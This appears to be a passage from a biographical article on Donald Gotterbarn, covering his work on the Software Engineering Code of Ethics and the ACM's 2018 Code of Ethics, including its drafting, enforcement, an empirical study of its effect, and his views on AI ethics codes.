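The code is also vague in places, partly because it leaves out technical methods. Gotterbarn and Miller discussed radiation treatment in Panama, where software miscalculated doses for 28 cancer patients in 2000 and 2001. Seventeen of them died. The program checked data for safety only when they were entered in certain ways, and unchecked treatment plans looked the same as checked ones. Gotterbarn and Miller argued that engineers who put the public first would have designed the data entry more carefully, especially after similar accidents with the Therac-25 radiation machine in the 1980s. That is plausible, but adequate checking is easier to define after an accident than before one.

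Gotterbarn acknowledged that there were "no realistic sanctions" for violating the code, because a software engineer doesn't have to join any society to work. He expected pressure to come instead from courts and legislators, who would begin to treat violations as negligence, and from customers, who would refuse to deal with companies that ignored the code. His only evidence for the prediction about customers was a comparison with those who already avoided companies with a low rating for their software process. The IEEE Computer Society later required people to adhere to the code to be certified as software engineering professionals, but this affects only those who want the certificate.

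Licensing could give a code more force, since a state can revoke a license. Texas had begun to license software engineers by the time Gotterbarn explained the new code in 1999, and he and his coauthors said that a follow-up project would work with licensing bodies. Davis thought it wiser to keep the code separate from licensing. People who oppose licensing may vote against a code that they see as a step toward it, and a code meant for licensing boards may have to permit conduct that a guide for individuals need not. The joint steering committee had avoided licensing during its seven years. Its successor did a little work on it, but had to dissolve after just over a year when the ACM withdrew over the issue.

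### Adoption

By late 1999 Gotterbarn could name six early adopters, which had taken up the code or built its principles into their own standards:

- Construx Software, in Washington State
- the Institute for Management Information Systems, in Britain
- Monmouth University's software engineering training for a US Army center
- Pointer Software Systems, in Israel
- a Siemens software development center in Bangalore
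- Britain's Royal Mail

He added that some employment contracts included the code. He also described a chief executive facing serious software problems who sent it to each department and asked which standards they were following. Gotterbarn was pleased enough to call the code "a success story" in the title of *Not All Codes Are Created Equal* (1999), less than a year after the societies approved it. The list shows that the code appealed to very different organizations, but it doesn't show how closely they followed it or whether their software improved.

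Ten years later Gotterbarn and Miller reported that many more organizations had adopted the code, and CSEP said these included computing societies around the world. Teachers have also used it; the University of Hawaii's *Module* on ethics in software engineering, for example, includes it among the readings. Davis was cautious about official translations, because translators have to decide the wording of every rule again and the societies would have to update each translation whenever they amended the original.

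Davis recommended a review every five or ten years, but in 2026 the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* page still carried version 5.2, with its 1999 copyright notice. The text has probably lasted this long partly because it avoids naming particular testing methods.

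## ACM's ethics committee, the 2018 Code, awards and present roles

The ACM's own code, unlike the Software Engineering Code, has been fully updated since the 1990s, and Gotterbarn chaired the task force that wrote the update. The ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE) was responsible for this work. COPE promotes and interprets the ACM Code, runs educational activities, recommends updates and investigates complaints against members.

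East Tennessee State University called Gotterbarn the chair of ACM's ethics committee in June 2018, but Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession* called him co-chair a month later. Marty Wolf of Bemidji State University in Minnesota has since taken over as chair. Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* for the year to June 2024 lists Gotterbarn as past chair and gives June 30, 2026 as the end of Wolf's term. Wikipedia's description of Gotterbarn as the current chair is out of date.

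### The code of 1992

According to Help Net Security, the ACM issued guidelines for professional conduct in 1966 and adopted a code of conduct in 1972. Bynum dates Parker's code to 1973. Gotterbarn told the university that in 1992 he was "helping develop the first code of ethics", but the ACM already had a code by then.

His remark makes more sense if he meant the first code of a new kind. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, including Gotterbarn, explained in an article that professional associations had traditionally used codes to establish their status or to regulate their members, with a review board to deter misconduct. The code that the ACM Council adopted on October 16, 1992 had a different purpose. The task force later wrote in *Making a Positive Impact*, published in Communications of the ACM, that this code replaced rules about particular technologies with broad aspirations and put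 educating members ahead of monitoring them.

### Updating the Code

By 2016 COPE was receiving many questions about artificial intelligence, machine learning and robotics, which the 1992 Code did not mention. Computers had also begun to influence who gets a tax audit or a heart transplant. The ACM Council asked COPE to update the Code. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Gotterbarn said that the project responded to the pace of technical change and not to particular scandals, such as the one over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. The first draft appeared in December 2016, more than a year before that scandal broke.

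ACM (2018) lists an executive committee of seven: Gotterbarn as chair, Bo Brinkman, Catherine Flick, Michael Kirkpatrick, Keith Miller, Kate Vazansky and Wolf. The larger task force included Simon Rogerson and Michael Davis, who had criticized the way Gotterbarn's earlier group wrote the Software Engineering Code.

The task force published three drafts and explained its changes each time. It took comments by email, on a discussion website and at conference workshops, and for the third draft it also surveyed ACM members about each principle. Kirkpatrick, in *ACM Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE)*, says that he rewrote the guidance under the principles using feedback from thousands of members. That is a small share of ACM's nearly 100,000 members, but far more than the 60 or so people who returned the magazine ballot on the Software Engineering Code.

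The 1992 Code told members to "take action not to discriminate". The first draft of the 2018 Code added the word "unfairly", because "discrimination" can also mean ordinary judgment. Commenters thought this might let people excuse discrimination they considered fair, so the second draft went back to the old wording.

In a later talk, *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil*, Gotterbarn and Wolf (2020) said that members had given the Code their "overwhelming assent" and that "disagree" sometimes meant a member wanted a stronger statement. They gave no figures, and members who answer a survey about ethics are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore it. The ACM announced the finished Code in July 2018.

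### Stakeholders, harm and the public good

The 1992 Code already asked members to contribute to society and human well-being. The update added that "all people are stakeholders in computing". The task force explained in Communications of the ACM that it added this because computing now affects almost everyone. The wording is close to the broad definition of a stakeholder in SoDIS.

The task force also asked professionals to give priority to the least advantaged when the interests of different groups conflict. It took this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. The Code's wording, "increased attention and priority", is looser because it leaves the professional to decide how much. Still, it gives a developer some direction in a case like the ambulance project, where a change could shorten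 the average journey but lengthen the wait for a remote village.

The provision on harm took more work. The first draft prohibited using computing in ways that harm users, the public, employers or any other stakeholder. Taken literally, this would forbid all weapons software, including some of the systems Gotterbarn had worked on for the navy. It could also forbid an accurate credit check, which harms an applicant who is refused a loan because of it.

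The second draft therefore defined harm as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust", and the task force gave self-defense and just war as common examples of harm that may be ethical. Some commenters still thought the principle inconsistent with military and police work, and others pointed out that nearly every system does some harm. In the third draft, published in *ACM Code of Ethics* in Communications of the ACM, the task force separated intended from unintended harm. People who build a system meant to cause harm must ensure that the harm is ethically justified and minimize any other harm. When harm is unintended, a system's builders must undo or reduce it as far as possible.

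This rule is more realistic, but it leaves the difficult question of what counts as "justified". Two engineers who disagree about whether a war is just could reach opposite conclusions about whether the rule lets them build a missile for it. The Code doesn't settle which of them is right, and the ACM probably couldn't do so without losing much of its membership.

The update also included a clause to settle conflicts between principles. The first draft made the public good "a central concern" in all professional work. The final version makes it "the central concern", and the clause now comes first among the principles for leaders. Some commenters called "the public good" too vague to be meaningful. The task force answered that a code for a global audience needs a broad term, and that people can share a general sense of good while disagreeing about particular cases.

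The task force was cautious about the word "must", which appeared three times in the third draft, against 76 uses of "should". If two principles conflict and a professional "must" follow both, any choice violates the Code, even a well-justified one. The task force made an exception in the draft preamble, which said that professionals "must always support the public good". But the final preamble says that they "should" reflect on the wider impacts of their work, "consistently supporting the public good". The wording of the Software Engineering Code had softened somewhat in a similar way between draft and final text.

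### Handling complaints

Expulsion was the only penalty in the 1992 Code. Gotterbarn told Xconomy that the ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under it, though "it didn't happen a lot". The task force wanted milder penalties for lesser violations and chances to put things right. Gotterbarn described the new approach as a dialogue: "We'll talk to you about it." He said the ACM might not invite an organization back if it let an employee go on bullying people at a conference.

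The detailed procedure is in a separate enforcement policy. Under ACM's 2022 version, anyone complaining about a member had to fill in a form, identify the provisions at issue and describe the facts, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. COPE's chair did the first review with help from committee members, and could accept late complaints or start a case without a complaint. COPE forms a temporary subcommittee for each investigation. Wolf reported "dozens of meetings" on complaints in the year to June 2024, and said the enforcement policy was updated in March 2024. The ACM's Publications Board has its own committee for ethics and plagiarism cases.

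People have disagreed about how much the ACM should reveal about its findings. According to Communications of the ACM, some members argued that conference organizers and people facing threats need to know who has broken the rules, and the ACM Council set up a committee in June 2021 to consider disclosure. Secrecy protects people from false accusations, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the Code has any force.

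### Does the Code change decisions?

The ACM describes its Code as a basis for ethical decision making. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill of North Carolina State University tested whether it works as one. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who each imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the ACM Code was the backbone of the company's culture, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. They told the control group only that the backbone was strong ethical standards.

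Everyone then read 11 short cases and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". The researchers took seven of the cases from questions that programmers had posted online and four from an older study of business students. In one, a developer could download company data onto a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who saw the Code chose to stay late, as did 47 of the 56 who didn't see it, which is 84% of each group. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any case, for students or professionals. The students saw the second draft of the update, because the final text wasn't ready, and the professionals saw the 2018 Code.

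The study is decent evidence that showing developers the Code shortly before a decision doesn't have a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. On a case about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the Code chose the first option, compared with 59% of those who didn't. With groups this small, a gap would have to reach roughly 18 percentage points to be statistically significant even in a single test, and the researchers rightly set a stricter standard because they ran many tests.

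The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the Code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. It measured what people said they would do after one brief exposure. It didn't test developers who had studied the Code for a semester or who needed something to show a manager when refusing an order, and they might act differently.

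Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State (2018) that keeping the Code up to date was still "an admirable thing for ACM to do", but that the profession now had to ask what else could promote ethical behavior. One possible answer came from a vignette resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. None of the 19 students who recognized the story said they would write such software, while students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software engineering research, concluded that news stories might make useful lessons but warned that the sample was very small.

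That is awkward for Gotterbarn, who had dismissed courses built on news stories as "pop ethics". But students who follow such scandals may already care more about ethics. The Volkswagen case is also about engineers deciding what to build, so it is much closer to the cases he wanted than a bank robbery story is.

In their 2020 talk, Gotterbarn and Wolf agreed that a list of principles on the wall achieves little, though they did not mention the experiment. They called it "ethics theater" and blamed what they called the Fatal Premise, the belief that good people don't need to think about ethics because evil is done by evil people. Gotterbarn had long assumed that most developers mean well, but in the talk he argued that meaning well is part of the problem because it makes people stop looking for harm.

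Gotterbarn and Wolf's remedy was a procedure called Proactive CARE, short for consider, analyze, review and evaluate. They suggested asking job candidates about a timer that switches a ventilator off for three hours after 22 hours of continuous use. A developer using CARE would first consider who is affected, including a patient who can't breathe without the machine and the nurse on duty when it stops. The developer would then analyze the technical facts to find out why the machine has to be switched off, review alternatives, such as an alarm that gives staff time to connect a second ventilator, and evaluate the safety and cost of each. CARE is much quicker than a full SoDIS analysis, which involves thousands of questions. Gotterbarn and Wolf reported no test of whether teams that use it make better decisions.

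### Views on artificial intelligence

Gotterbarn's opinions on AI mostly extend his opinions on other software. In 2018 he told East Tennessee State University that with machine learning "predictability becomes more difficult, so your responsibility is greater". Some people instead excuse developers for behavior they couldn't foresee, but the 2018 Code is consistent with Gotterbarn's view. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, the Code requires its developers to keep reassessing them while people use the system, or not to deploy it.

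The task force nevertheless refused to add principles specifically for AI. It thought that the right conduct followed from the general principles, and that COPE could update supporting materials more easily than it could update the Code. Gotterbarn had given a similar reason for leaving testing methods out of the Software Engineering Code.

He was more critical of the AI codes that other organizations were writing. In *Rapid technological Change Making Good AI*, a presentation to a United Nations commission in Geneva, Gotterbarn (2019) mentioned that the European Union, Microsoft and the Southern Baptists had each produced their own standards. He called an endless supply of unique codes "dangerous" and compared it to having a different defibrillator on every wall. He also worried that people would treat such codes as boxes to check. In the 2020 talk, he and Wolf made fun of the thinking behind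 them: "No one has ever thought of this before, so I must do it myself."

Gotterbarn's 1999 argument that software engineers needed a separate code is a good starting point for defending such codes. Someone who trains a system on people's medical or criminal records also faces decisions that a general code barely addresses, such as whose records to leave out and which uses to refuse. Raicu, in *Three Recent Calls for a Tech Code of Ethics*, quotes the web developer Maciej Ceglowski, who wanted a code to guide the use of machine learning on human beings, so that young people entering the industry would share a sense of what is acceptable. A code written for companies or governments can also cover people who will never join the ACM.

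Gotterbarn's objection applies more strongly to the number of codes than to special rules for AI. A company that can choose among dozens of codes, or write its own, can adopt one that permits what it already does. A single AI supplement to a common code would avoid most of that problem. He seems open to something like this, since he suggested in Geneva that codes should begin from common principles and include a "never do" list.

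He made these statements between 2018 and 2020, before chatbots were widely used, so they may not reflect his opinion of current systems. In the year to June 2024, he and Wolf were exploring the Code's role in AI ethics, and that June he began working with UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, on using the Code in an accountability framework for AI.

### Awards and present roles

Gotterbarn almost certainly won the Making a Difference Award from SIGCAS, the ACM's group on computers and society, in 2002. SIGCAS lists him as that year's winner, and Jewett's *SIGCAS Annual Report* records that the 2003 award went to James Moor, although the heading of SIGCAS's interview with Gotterbarn dates his award to 2003. The group gives the award to people who have had a significant influence on how computers and society interact and who promote awareness of ethical issues in computing.

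The International Society for Ethics and Information Technology gave him its Weizenbaum Award in 2010. He has also received the award for Outstanding Contribution to ACM and three faculty awards for scholarship from his college at East Tennessee State University.

Gotterbarn received an ACM Presidential Award in 2018. SIGCSE's *2018 ACM Presidential Awards* says it was for his role as "chief architect" of the ACM's code of ethics, and the university added that it recognized 25 years of service. "Chief architect" fairly describes his part in the 2018 Code, though he had six colleagues on the executive committee. For the 1992 Code, his own word "helping" is probably more accurate.

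He remained active on the committee after giving up the chair. In the year to June 2024 he was COPE's liaison to the ACM's professional development committee and to the Institute for the Certification of Computing Professionals. He also represented the ACM in two groups within the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a federation of computing societies that had recently adopted the ACM Code as its own. He was working with IFIP on what should follow, and with the British Computer Society on whether to adopt the Code too. He and Wolf were responsible for a series of twelve articles to help people use it.

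In September 2025 ACM still described Gotterbarn as a longstanding leader of COPE and offered him as a speaker on subjects such as computer ethics and why systems fail. It also said he had recently advised the United Nations on using AI in developing countries. In June 2024 ten of COPE's 21 members were late in their careers and only one was at an early stage, and the committee was reorganizing its leadership to make succession easier.
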